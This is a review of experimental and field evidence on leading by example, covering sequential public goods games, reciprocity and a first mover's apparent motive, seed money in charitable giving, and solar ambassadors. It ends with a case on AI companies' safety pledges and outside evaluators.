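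Followers copied 80.6% of contributions and 92.2% of decisions to keep the unit. A first mover's contribution raised the chance that the follower would contribute by about 73 percentage points, more than twice the roughly 33 points needed to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish first mover with the middle return. First movers seem to have expected this from the start, since 75% of those with the middle return contributed in the first round. Followers copied 69% of contributions in that round.

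Followers also earned more by copying a first mover's contribution, averaging 91.0 pence if they contributed and 85.9 pence if they did not, close to the 5-pence gain that the theory predicts. Over the whole session, visible first moves raised first movers' average earnings from £10.10 to £11.70 and followers' from £10.40 to £12.30.

When followers knew the return, making the first move visible did much less to raise contributions. First movers contributed somewhat more often at the middle return, but followers copied only a third of these contributions, just enough for a selfish first mover to break even. The share of followers who contributed fell from 27% when they could not see the first move to 9% when they could. Some had presumably contributed in the hope that their partner had too, but followers who saw the first move usually learned that their partner had not contributed, and in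 that case they never did either.

At the middle return, every 100 pairs made 43 contributions when the first move was hidden and 36 when it was visible. Given how followers responded, first movers would have had to contribute about 32% of the time, rather than 27%, to close this gap. Across all three returns, neither total contributions nor earnings changed significantly.

Clark and Sefton's experiments on the sequential prisoner's dilemma produced a similar response. In a game equivalent to m = 0.8, followers cooperated 37% of the time after a cooperative first move and 3% of the time otherwise. At that return, a first mover breaks even if cooperating raises the follower's cooperation rate by 25 percentage points. The observed difference was 34 points, so cooperating earned slightly more than defecting, but only 32% of first movers cooperated.

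Potters and colleagues conclude that information, rather than reciprocity, explains most of the success of visible first moves in their game. The comparison between known and hidden returns supports them, but it does not rule out some reciprocity when returns were hidden. Copying a contribution cost the follower 10 pence at the known middle return but earned the follower about 5 pence on average when the return was hidden. Some followers may have copied in both cases to return a favour, but at these payoffs there were too few of them to raise contributions when the return was known.

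Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) found a similar result in a Japanese experiment that let team members determine who would lead and who would follow. When members had different information about the team's productivity, those who expected it to be higher led and the others followed. This pattern did not appear when everyone had full information or when the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

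### When reciprocity was stronger

Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, also gave the first mover private information in their experiment but reached a different conclusion. When the follower could see the first mover's effort, leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

They also tested a second device from Hermalin's theory, in which the first mover gives up part of her payoff. This sacrifice worked as a truthful signal when the follower did not receive the money, but not when the follower did. *Leadership by Signaling in Teams* (2002), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, reports that first movers did not use such payments to communicate truthfully.

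One possible explanation is that followers who receive money work harder to repay it, whatever the return to effort. A first mover who knows that the return is low would then also gain from paying, so followers could learn little about the return from the payment. When the first mover instead gives up money that nobody receives, followers have nothing to repay. If this is right, reciprocity can make a visible sacrifice raise effort more, even though followers learn less from it about the return.

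Several design differences may explain the disagreement about effort. Potters and colleagues point out that their game has a single equilibrium, which is efficient and pays both players equally. Meidinger and Villeval's signalling game is more complicated and has several equilibria, all of them inefficient and with unequal payoffs. Its players therefore have less reason to settle on the signalling outcome and may instead use simpler rules, such as matching the other player's effort.

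The two experiments also differed in whether players met again. Meidinger and Villeval used a repeated game, which gives reciprocity more scope than random matching does. A follower who will meet the same first mover again may seem grateful when returning a favour but be acting selfishly to keep the cooperation going, as the opportunist did in the long games of Kreps and colleagues.

These two studies differ in more than one way, so they cannot show which difference mattered. A single equilibrium is not enough, since Potters and colleagues cite a market experiment in which play hardly moved towards the only equilibrium. The evidence for signalling is therefore clearest in simple games where partners change, and reciprocity may matter more in lasting teams.

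### The average effect

In most experiments on leading by example, the first mover has no private information about the return. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pools individual decisions from 14 of these experiments. In each, the experimenters picked the first mover at random and kept the groups together for 10 to 20 rounds. The main comparison uses 369 groups from the 11 experiments that also had groups without a first mover.

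People contributed an average of 37.9% of their endowment in groups without a first mover and 50.7% in groups with one. In the groups with a first mover, first movers contributed 59.6% and followers 47.8%. These averages for groups with a first mover include three experiments that had no comparison groups. In the other eleven experiments, groups with a first mover contributed about 13 percentage points more than groups without one, or 11 after adjustment for features such as group size and the return on contributions.

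Part of that increase came from the first mover's own generosity. Followers' contributions are a better measure of the first mover's influence, and they were about 10 points higher than those of people in groups without a first mover. This moderate effect appeared even though followers had nothing to learn about the return. Potters and colleagues found no such gain with known returns, but their players changed partners every round and each first mover had only one follower.

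Results also varied widely. Average contributions were higher with a first mover in eight of the eleven experiments and lower in three, including Gächter and Renner's, where they were 48% with a first mover and 51% without. At the other extreme, contributions in an experiment by Eisenkopf were 61% with a first mover and 30% without. In a study by Moxnes and van der Heijden, first movers contributed 85% and followers contributed 25%, which was still more than the 14% that people contributed without a first mover.

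Contributions usually decline over the rounds of a public goods game. Here they fell by about 1.2 points per round without a first mover and 0.7 with one. This difference is not reliable, because it loses statistical significance when Eisenkopf and Kölpin leave out one of the experiments. The higher level of contributions with a first mover remains significant in the same check. First movers did not cut their contributions faster than followers did, even though followers kept giving less than first movers.

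A second meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), also found that first movers significantly increase contributions. Followers gave about 79% of what the first mover gave, almost the same ratio as in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data. Both reviews draw on the same literature, so their agreement is reassuring but does not independently confirm the result.

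First movers were more effective when they could punish or reward others, and less effective when the role rotated. Eisenkopf and Kölpin likewise found that groups with a rotating first mover contributed 13 to 17 points less than groups with a permanent one. Few of their experiments used rotation, so other differences between the studies may explain some of this gap.

### What it costs to go first

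Because followers only partly match the first mover's contribution, the first mover ends up with less than they do. Gächter and Renner called this the "leader's curse". The table shows its size in their design, with groups of four, 20 tokens per person and a return of 0.4, using the average contribution rates from Eisenkopf and Kölpin.

| | Tokens contributed | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a group without a first mover | 7.6 | 24.6 |
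| First mover | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |

The first mover earns about as much as it would in a group without a first mover, and the followers receive the whole gain. This fits Eichenseer's finding that first movers are usually no worse off than the average player in a game without one. This division of the gain also helps explain why few people want the role.

Earning less than the followers does not mean that the first mover would do better by keeping its tokens. In the group of four, each contributed token costs the first mover 0.6, because it gets back 0.4. If each of the three followers responds by contributing r tokens more, the first mover gets back another 3 × 0.4 × r. Contributing therefore pays when r is at least 0.5. For a group of N and a return of q, the condition is

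r ≥ (1 − q) / (q(N − 1)).

With one follower, this becomes the threshold for the two-player game. In the pooled data, followers contributed about 0.7 tokens more for each additional token from the first mover. If that figure measures how followers respond to the first mover, a first mover that cares only about its own earnings should contribute, even though it will then earn less than the others.

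The figure may overstate how strongly followers responded. First movers chose their own contributions, and in groups that stayed together they may have given more because their followers had been generous in earlier rounds. But the figure is well above 0.5, so followers should hesitate to treat a first mover's lower earnings as proof of goodwill.

### How one contribution leads to others

Eisenkopf and Kölpin explain these patterns with a model in which each member of a group either contributes its whole endowment or keeps it. Everyone dislikes earning less than others. Conditional cooperators also dislike earning more than others, while free riders do not mind. Let α be the strength of the dislike of being behind, β the strength of a conditional cooperator's dislike of being ahead, and x the share of free riders that a member expects among the others. If all members choose at the same time,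 a conditional cooperator is willing to contribute when

x < (q + β − 1) / (α + β).

At q = 0.4 and α = β = 0.9, for example, x must be below 1/6. If one member of a group of four has already contributed, only two of a follower's three fellow members can still turn out to be free riders. The follower can therefore tolerate a larger share of free riders among those two, up to 1/4. In general, a first contribution multiplies the limit by (N − 1)/(N − 2). If the first mover keeps its endowment instead, no follower contributes at these values.

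Free riders have a reason to contribute first as well. When the conditional cooperators among the followers copy the first mover, it gains by contributing if

x < (qN − 1) / (α + q(N − 1)),

which is about 29% in the example. The first mover's own dislike of being ahead does not enter this condition. If everyone knows that 20% of people are free riders, both types contribute when they go first, and the contribution reveals nothing about type. It still works, because it leaves one fewer member who might free ride. Without a first mover, nobody would contribute, since 20% is more than 1/6.

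In practice, players do not know how many free riders there are. Eisenkopf and Kölpin suggest that a contribution can then also raise followers' estimate of the number of cooperators. They do not work this out formally, but a numerical example shows how it could happen.

Suppose that members of the group of four think it equally likely that 10% or 60% of people are free riders. Each member's own type is some evidence about which figure is right. A conditional cooperator therefore thinks 10% is more likely and expects about 25.4% of the others to be free riders. Because this is below 29%, it is willing to contribute as a first mover. A free rider moving first expects about 53% and keeps its endowment.

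Followers can therefore infer from a contribution that the first mover is a conditional cooperator. This lowers their estimate of x from 25.4%, slightly above the 25% they can tolerate, to about 18%, so the conditional cooperators among them contribute too. They would not follow an uninformative contribution. Followers can infer the first mover's type here only because free riders expect others to be like themselves. A more optimistic free rider would also contribute, so followers would learn less from a contribution.

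### Larger groups

By committing, the first mover removes one possible free rider, but this matters less as the group grows. It doubles the share of free riders that a follower can tolerate in a group of three, and raises it by a quarter in a group of six and by only 1% in a group of 100. The effect on followers' estimate of how many cooperators there are need not shrink as the group grows, because the first mover's act is the same evidence in a group of any size.

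Eisenkopf and Kölpin's regressions show that the benefit of a first mover shrinks as groups get larger, although they summarise it as growing. Larger groups contributed more with or without a first mover, but the gain from having one fell by 5 or 6 percentage points with each additional member. The estimates imply a gain of about 17 points in groups of three, 11 or 12 in groups of four, and roughly none in groups of six.

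An experiment by the same two economists compared group sizes directly, with a return of 0.5 for both. In groups of three, a first mover raised average contributions from 38% to 52%. In groups of six, contributions were 77% without a first mover and 73% with one. The larger groups already contributed so much that an example had little room to raise contributions further. The main comparison includes only 42 groups of six and no larger groups, which is too little evidence to conclude that first movers cannot influence large groups.

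Followers in larger groups also matched the first mover less closely. For each additional token from the first mover, each follower contributed about 0.75 tokens more in groups of three, but only about 0.5 more in groups of six. To break even in a group of six, the first mover needs each of the five followers to add 0.2 tokens if the return is 0.5, or 0.8 tokens if the return is 0.2. At the observed 0.5 tokens, the first mover therefore gains money by contributing at the higher return and loses money at the lower one.

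### What followers may have believed

The players in these experiments risked little money. In the Nottingham game, copying the first mover's contribution cost a follower 10 pence when the return was known to be the middle one, and participants took home an average of £11.52. They never learned who their partners were, so a first mover's choice could not affect their reputation outside the laboratory. Ten of the 14 experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled took place in Germany. People may respond differently when the stakes are large or when they know the first mover's history.

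Choosing the first mover at random ensures that the effect comes from the act and not from the kind of person who volunteers, but it also excludes volunteering, which could itself be a signal. In *Endogenous Leadership*, Arbak and Villeval let people volunteer to go first. Some volunteers seemed to care about the team's result, while others were more self-interested. The volunteers improved efficiency, but they had no more influence on others than first movers who had not chosen the role.

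A follower's response is also poor evidence of what it thought about the first mover's motive. In *Endogenous leadership in teams* (2005), Huck and Rey Biel showed that leading by example benefits a team whose members simply dislike differences in effort. These members copy a hard-working first mover without forming any view of its intentions. A follower in the Nottingham experiment could likewise copy the first mover just because it had inferred that the return was good.

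Eisenkopf and Kölpin suggest varying the first mover's other options so that the same contribution looks kind in one treatment and unkind in another. This would separate responses to a kind intention from responses to the contribution itself. They knew of no leading-by-example experiment that had done this in sufficient detail.

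## Laboratory experiments on the first mover's apparent motive

Experimenters have varied the first mover's apparent motive while keeping its act the same. They have mostly used two-player games in which the first mover gives the follower money, or control over money, and the follower decides how much to give back.

Theories of reciprocity differ on whether the first mover's motive affects how followers respond. In outcome-based theories, people care only about who ends up with what, so the motive has no effect. In intention-based theories, followers repay acts they consider kind, and the same act can seem more or less kind depending on the reason for it.

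Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini (2007), in *Testing Theories of Reciprocity*, write an intention-based follower's utility as

U = π + ρφσ,

where π is its own payoff, φ is how kind it thinks the first move was, σ is how kind its reply is, and ρ is how much it cares about reciprocity. They suggest that a selfish motive multiplies φ by 1 − δ. If δ is 0, motive has no effect. If δ is 1, the follower sees no kindness to repay. Anything in between is a discount.

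### Giving up a sure payment

*Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) makes the simplest comparison, between a trust game in which the first mover could choose whether to trust the follower and one in which it had to. Followers repaid trust more often when the first mover had a choice. A theory in which followers care only about outcomes cannot explain this difference. However, the first mover could have chosen to trust out of kindness or for profit, and the experiment does not show whether followers care which.

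Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich (2025), in *Positive reciprocity when motives are ambiguous*, varied both the first mover's choice and the likely reason for it. Every follower divided 70 cents with the other player, either giving 50 and keeping 20 or giving 20 and keeping 50. In one version, the other player had done nothing. In two others, the other player had given up a sure payment of 35 or 70 cents to let the follower decide, and the follower would otherwise have received nothing.

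| What the first mover gave up | Could it gain by doing so? | Followers who gave it 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as it had no move | – | 19.8% |
| 35 cents | Yes, up to 15 cents | 50.7% |
| 70 cents | No | 59.2% |

The experimenters recruited 7,792 American adults online and analysed the 6,983 who passed their attention checks. About 1,300 of those analysed were followers responding to a first move. The experimenters preregistered their prediction of this ordering, and both steps in it are statistically significant.

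None of the established theories predicts all three rates. A follower who cares only about outcomes would behave the same way in every version. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, a first mover that expects to gain deserves no repayment, so its giving up 35 cents should affect the follower no more than if it had no move to make. Two later theories, one by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger and the other by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, predict the same response to both sacrifices.

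David Levine's theory, in which people reward others for being altruistic, also fails. It correctly implies that a larger sacrifice is better evidence of altruism. But it assumes that nobody values another person's money more than their own, and a follower who chooses the generous division gives up 30 cents to give the first mover 30 cents more.

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich propose a theory in which a follower can repay an ambiguous act without deciding whether kindness or self-interest was behind it, because the theory gives each act a kindness score. The score is 1 if the act helps the follower at the first mover's expense and 1 − θ if it helps both, where θ varies from one follower to another.

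Motive may not explain all of the difference between 50.7% and 59.2%. If the follower kept the larger share, a first mover that had given up a sure payment of 70 cents ended up 50 cents worse off than if it had taken the payment, while one that had given up 35 cents ended up only 15 cents worse off. Some followers may have wanted to spare the first mover the larger loss, whatever they thought of its motive.

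Proving good intentions in this way was expensive. A first mover that gave up 35 cents got back an average of 35.2 cents, so an opportunist would have almost exactly broken even. One that gave up 70 cents got back only 37.8 cents, so giving up another 35 cents brought in less than 3 cents more.

### When the first mover did not expect a reply

Another way to rule out a selfish motive is to have the first mover act before it knows the follower can reply. Stanca and colleagues did this with 96 economics students in Milan. Each player had 20 tokens. The first mover could send any number of them to the follower, who received three times that amount and could then send tokens back on the same terms. In one treatment, everyone knew about both stages from the start. In the other, the second stage came as a surprise, so the follower knew the first mover could not have been hoping for a return.

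First movers gave a median of 6.5 tokens when they knew that a reply was possible and 3 when they did not. To avoid comparing replies to different gifts, the experimenters asked each follower how much they would return for every possible gift from 0 to 20 tokens. The median answer was 4 tokens in both treatments, but followers' answers depended more closely on the size of the gift when the first mover had not known that a reply was possible. The correlation between gifts and returns, calculated for each follower, averaged 0.79 in that treatment and 0.59 in the other.

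With only 24 followers per treatment, the statistical evidence for this difference is modest. A one-sided test of the averages gives p = 0.03, but one that compares ranks gives p = 0.10. In the version published in 2009, Stanca and colleagues also conclude that reciprocity is stronger when followers can rule out a strategic motive.

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich argue that differences in how followers judge small gifts may have hidden a larger effect. Suppose a first mover that does not expect a reply gives 5 of its 20 tokens. Compared with the 5 smaller gifts it could have made, this gift is a sacrifice and scores 1. Compared with the 15 larger ones, it helps the first mover at the follower's expense and scores −1 + θ. The average is −0.5 + 0.75θ, which is positive only if θ is above two-thirds. The same gift can therefore seem kind to a follower that expects people to be selfish (high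 θ) and mean to one that doesn't (low θ).

Other experimenters varied how likely a selfish motive was without removing it. In both experiments in *Perceived motives and reciprocity* (Orhun, 2018), followers repaid the same helpful act less when the first mover was more likely to have had a strategic reason for it. *Reciprocating to Strategic Kindness*, which appears to describe the same research, links this decline to followers' beliefs about how altruistic the first mover was.

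Strassmair (2009) found no such effect. She varied the probability that the follower in a trust game could reply, which changes how much a first mover can hope to get back. Her results suggest that the prospect of a reward did not make the first move seem less kind or reduce what followers gave in return.

### When players expect to meet again

An opportunist may also honor someone's trust in one meeting to be trusted again in the next. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, tested how much others trust someone who behaves this way. They had 196 participants at the University of Stavanger play a trust game in which a sender could send up to 100 units. The responder received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return.

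Each participant played once with each of four partners, then once more with the same four after a reminder of what had happened the first time. 102 participants knew from the start that they would meet again, while the other 94 found out only after the first set of games. Here the motive behind the responder's first return is in doubt, and the sender has to interpret that return before deciding whether to trust the responder again.

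Players who knew there would be a second meeting trusted more and returned more in the first. But senders who had been repaid in the first meeting trusted the responder significantly more in the second if that meeting was a surprise. Their greater trust was justified, since senders in the second meeting made an average of 28% on what they sent if the meeting was a surprise and lost an average of 22% if everyone had expected it.

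Pairs also cooperated in both meetings more often when the second was a surprise. This is harder to explain. If selfish responders simply imitated trustworthy ones in the first meeting, knowing about the second should have produced at least as much cooperation over the two meetings. Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that strategic incentives crowded out some genuine reciprocity. They published the study in 2016 as *Does strategic kindness crowd out prosocial behavior?*

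However, some of the difference in returns may come from the responders' planning rather than from judgements of motives. Those who knew about both meetings could plan from the start to keep the money in the second, while those surprised by the second meeting had no time to form such a plan.

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich use the same idea to explain why cooperation usually breaks down near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players may feel that they owe little for their partner's earlier cooperation if they attribute most of it to self-interest. Many researchers have instead taken the breakdown as evidence that people have little desire to repay kindness, since a long history of cooperation should give them plenty to repay.

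### When followers notice a selfish motive but still repay

Followers can recognise that a generous act is self-serving and still repay it just as much. In *Nice to You, Nicer to Me*, Woods and Servátka (2017) call a generous act self-serving if it raises the first mover's highest possible payoff by more than it raises the follower's. In their first experiment, 77 pairs of students in New Zealand played a game in which the first mover could go in or stay out. If the first mover went in, the follower received $20 to divide between the two of them. If the first mover stayed out, the follower got nothing and the first mover either gained $4 or lost $2.

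By going in, the first mover therefore gave up $4 in one treatment and avoided losing $2 in the other. Followers rated the generosity of this choice 3.30 on a five-point scale in the first treatment and 2.73 in the second. Yet they gave the first mover almost the same amount in both, $5.45 and $5.42.

One possible reason is that first movers could expect to profit in both treatments, since even $5.45 is more than the $4 they gave up. Followers therefore had reason to suspect self-interest even in the supposedly selfless treatment. Woods and Servátka add that the game may have been too strict a test, because earlier experiments with it found that followers' replies hardly depend on what the first mover gives up.

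Their second experiment, with 111 new pairs, used a different game. The first mover could keep 10 points or give the follower 10 tokens to divide. Each token was worth 3 points to the follower and either 2 or 6 to the first mover. At 6 points, the first mover had much more to gain by handing over the tokens. But followers also had more reason to return them, since each was worth more to the first mover. The experimenters therefore could not simply compare followers' choices at the two values.

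They therefore added a treatment in which a random draw set the value after the first mover had chosen. The follower learned the value before replying and knew that the first mover had decided without knowing it.

| Value of a returned token to the first mover | First mover knew the value | Random draw set the value later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 27.0% of all points | 20.7% |
| 6 points | 40.4% | 50.1% |

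Each percentage is the first mover's average share of the points. First movers that knew a token was worth only 2 points seem more generous than those that did not know the value, and they received a larger share on average. Those that knew it was worth 6 points seem less generous, and they received a smaller share. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.245 and p = 0.142), and Woods and Servátka conclude that followers do not respond to self-serving motives.

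The experiments may have been too small to support such a firm conclusion. When the act seemed more selfish, followers gave 23% less in the first comparison and 19% less in the second, which would be a substantial effect if real. If the true difference were the 8.5 percentage points that Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich found, an experiment with 40 followers per treatment would produce a statistically significant result only a little more than one time in ten.

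### Discount or refusal

When the first mover gave up 35 cents, an ambiguous act, the share of generous followers rose by 31 percentage points, compared with 39 points when the first mover gave up 70 cents, a clearly kind act. The ambiguous act's effect was about a fifth smaller on average, so suspicion did not eliminate followers' response.

This average does not show how individual followers responded. Suppose each follower would pay some amount to return a clearly kind act, suspicion lowers that amount by 20%, and choosing the generous division costs 30 cents. A follower who would have paid up to 40 cents will now pay up to 32, and still chooses the generous division. One who would have paid up to 35 will now pay only 28, and keeps the larger share. Both discount the act by the same proportion, but the second appears to refuse outright to return the kindness.

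The followers in Milan could choose how much to return for each gift, so their answers give more detail. When the first mover might have been hoping for a return, 15 of the 24 still returned significantly more for larger gifts, compared with 20 of 24 when it could not have been. Six of the 24 ignored the size of the gift when a selfish motive was possible, and one did when it was not. Some of these six may have returned the same positive amount for every gift rather than nothing.

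### Judging a hidden motive from the timing of the act

Followers may also look for clues to a motive that nobody has revealed. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich tested one such clue, how quickly the first mover acts, with 235 undergraduates in San Diego. Each player had $2 and could keep it or give it up so that the other player received $4. When the experimenters decided who went first, 21 of the 31 followers who received a gift (68%) gave in return.

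In other sessions, either player could go first at any time during a countdown of 20, 60 or 120 seconds. A player who gave early passed up the chance to wait for the other's gift, keep their own $2 and end up with $6. Followers repaid 30 of 33 gifts (91%) made in the first fifth of the countdown, a significantly higher rate than in the standard game.

Repayment was also lower for later gifts. A regression estimates a repayment rate of 97% for an immediate gift and 8% for one made at the last moment, but this exaggerates the effect of timing. Followers that received a late gift had also chosen to wait, so they may have been less willing to cooperate in the first place. This is less of a problem for early gifts, because those followers had not waited long.

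An opportunist could also give quickly. At a repayment rate of 91%, this would earn it an average of $3.64. Waiting earns it $6 if the other player gives first and $2 if neither gives, so waiting is better only if it thinks the other player has at least a 41% chance of giving first. An opportunist that thinks the chance is lower would give immediately, and the follower could not tell it from a generous player. The participants played only once, so the experiment does not show whether opportunists would learn to give quickly or whether followers would then stop trusting quick gifts.

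## Field evidence: donors, neighbours and AI companies

Outside the laboratory, followers often know who moved first, and the cause is real. Researchers have less control over what followers infer. Followers may infer from a visible first act that the cause is worthwhile (the value channel), that the first mover is cooperative (the type channel) or that others will join in (the expectations channel). Three field studies measured the effect of such an act, but each only partly separates these channels.

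### Seed money in a university campaign

For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida to raise money for a new environmental policy centre at a university. All the households had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. The economists randomly divided them into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. They told two groups that the university had already obtained 10% of the price, two that it had obtained 33%, and two that it had obtained 67%. In each pair, they also promised one group a refund if it missed its target.

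| Seed money | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

More people gave when the seed was larger, and their gifts were larger, although the university needed less from them. It needed $5.40 per household with the smallest seed and $2 with the largest. Giving would have fallen if donors had treated the seed as a substitute for their own gifts, as in Varian's model.

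James Andreoni had predicted the increase because a large seed can stop a project that needs a minimum sum from getting stuck at zero, as in the threshold game of Bracha and colleagues. A refund does the same, so by his reasoning the seed should have made little difference to the groups promised one. But their donations rose from $379 to $1,775, while donations in the groups without a refund rose from $202 to $1,485. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore doubted Andreoni's explanation and thought a more promising one was that the seed signals the charity's quality. They also considered that it might show donors the right amount to give, but they could not separate these explanations.

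The experiment can't separate the value channel from the expectations channel. It also provides almost no evidence about the first donor's type, because the letters did not name who had provided the seed money. Every group had seed money, so the experiment only compares larger first gifts with smaller ones.

Each extra dollar of seed money brought in about 79 cents from other donors. A first donor who expected this response would gain by giving if a dollar for the centre was worth at least 56 cents to her, since 0.56 × 1.79 is about 1. If she expected no response, it would have to be worth a full dollar. A donor with fairly modest enthusiasm for the cause could therefore still make a large lead gift.

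### Neighbours who installed solar panels

In a Connecticut programme called Solarize, volunteer "ambassadors" encouraged people in their towns to buy rooftop solar panels at a group price. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the programme themselves. Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, found that across 58 towns these ambassadors recruited 62.8% more residents than ambassadors who had not bought panels through the programme. A near-final draft with the same title, by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, put the difference at 38% across 56 towns, so the estimate changed a good deal between versions.

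An ambassador who has no solar panels can only say that they are a good buy. Buying them is a worse deal for someone who privately thinks they are poor value, and a separating equilibrium, in which sincere and insincere ambassadors act differently, depends on that difference.

Ambassadors chose whether to install solar panels, and the most enthusiastic may have been both more likely to install and better at recruiting. To separate the effect of installing from that of enthusiasm, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used roof suitability to predict which ambassadors installed. An ambassador could install only if the roof was suitable, which depends on its structure and shading and should have nothing to do with enthusiasm. With this method, they estimated that an ambassador's installation added about 27 others in the town (95% confidence interval 10 to 45), whereas the direct comparison had given 19.

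This method accounts for differences that existed before the ambassador decided whether to install panels, but not for what the ambassador gained by installing, such as the ability to answer questions about the process from experience. The draft nevertheless lists such knowledge among the problems that the method solves. Neighbours who knew that an ambassador's roof was too shaded had no reason to take the missing panels as a sign of doubt, so either most of them did not know, or installing helped for some reason other than the signal.

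Three online survey experiments tested the signal more directly. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador and rated how likely they would be to install solar panels on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if not. In the second, 399 people also learned what the ambassador had said about solar power in private. Their average rating was 4.89 when an ambassador without panels privately believed in them, and 2.46 when an ambassador with panels privately doubted them. A third experiment found a smaller effect for four other unusual behaviours, including buying carbon offsets for flights.

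The second experiment is good evidence for the value channel. If an ambassador's panels influenced people mainly by suggesting that others were installing them, the ambassador's private doubts should have mattered less. But respondents only stated their intentions, and the researchers told them what the ambassador really thought, which real neighbours have to guess. The experiment also did not test the type channel, because none of its ambassadors stood to gain by exploiting people who followed their example.

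### Local authorities in Bolivia

In *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Jack and Recalde (2015) studied giving among 580 people in 52 rural communities in Bolivia. Participants earned 35 bolivianos for completing a survey and 10 for attending, together about a day's farm wage. They could then give some of the money to buy environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book. In some groups, everyone gave in private. In others, either the community's elected president or a randomly chosen member publicly announced a gift before the rest gave in private.

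| | Nobody gives first | Random member gives first | Elected authority gives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's average gift | – | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Other members' average gift | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 |

Jack and Recalde estimate that an authority's example raised the group's total giving by about 20%, or 9.4 bolivianos, with a standard error of 5.2. A randomly chosen member's example did not raise the total. In the simple averages, nearly all of the gain came from the authority's own larger gift. In the adjusted estimates, followers account for more of the gain, but only about 3.5 bolivianos in total across four or five people.

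Followers responded to both large and small first gifts. When nobody went first, about 38% of people gave at least 10 bolivianos. That share was about 15 percentage points higher when an authority had first given 10 or more, and 18 points lower when the authority had given less. Jack and Recalde let the authorities choose their own gifts, so these differences may partly reflect which authorities chose to be generous.

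The researchers tested the value channel by letting half of the participants inspect the books before giving. Those who had not seen the books responded more strongly to the authority's gift, as expected if they took it as a sign of the books' quality. But those who had seen the books also gave more after a large gift, so information about quality can't be the whole explanation. It may still explain more than the comparison suggests, because even followers who had inspected the books may have thought the authority was a better judge of them. The study did not measure what followers expected of one another.

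The evidence on type is suggestive. Random members who resembled a typical authority, for example in education and wealth, had about as much influence as actual authorities. People may have trusted these members' judgement, wanted to be associated with them or felt a stronger duty to reciprocate. The visible gift was a poor guide to private generosity. Authorities who gave in private gave no more than other people, although there were only eight of them.

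### A pledge between rival AI companies

The AI industry offers a case with much higher stakes and no experimental control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies first admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access who would check whether a company follows its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, whatever others did.

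Sam Altman, chief executive of its main rival, OpenAI, soon agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to give evaluators employee-level access too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse a specific policy.

Altman did not need to know Amodei's motive to match his first step, admitting evaluators. OpenAI can gain or lose by admitting them whether or not Anthropic is sincere. Motive matters more for the second step, slowing down, because a company that slows down loses ground if its rival only pretends to. Amodei presents the evaluators as the way to verify promises to slow down.

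In September both pledges were still announcements. Anthropic began to carry out its own on 15 October, when it said that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

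These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* described OpenAI's evaluators as something the company had promised. On 2 December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both companies' commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but judged that they had not entirely "survived contact with reality". He thought the companies were letting evaluators in without the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property. None of these accounts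 gives terms for OpenAI like those between Anthropic and METR, so it is unclear how far OpenAI had matched the first move by December.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had also moved first in 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called the policy the first of its kind and noted that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's announcement of a revised policy in October 2024, which repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

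In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). As in the contribution game, cooperating alone would have left Anthropic behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gave a related reason for not stopping, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

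Critics thought the promise had failed once it became hard to keep. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the revision *The end of voluntary pauses*. Mowshowitz, responding to the November essay, saw no explanation of why Amodei expected Anthropic to notice if it could no longer build AI safely, and then to stop.

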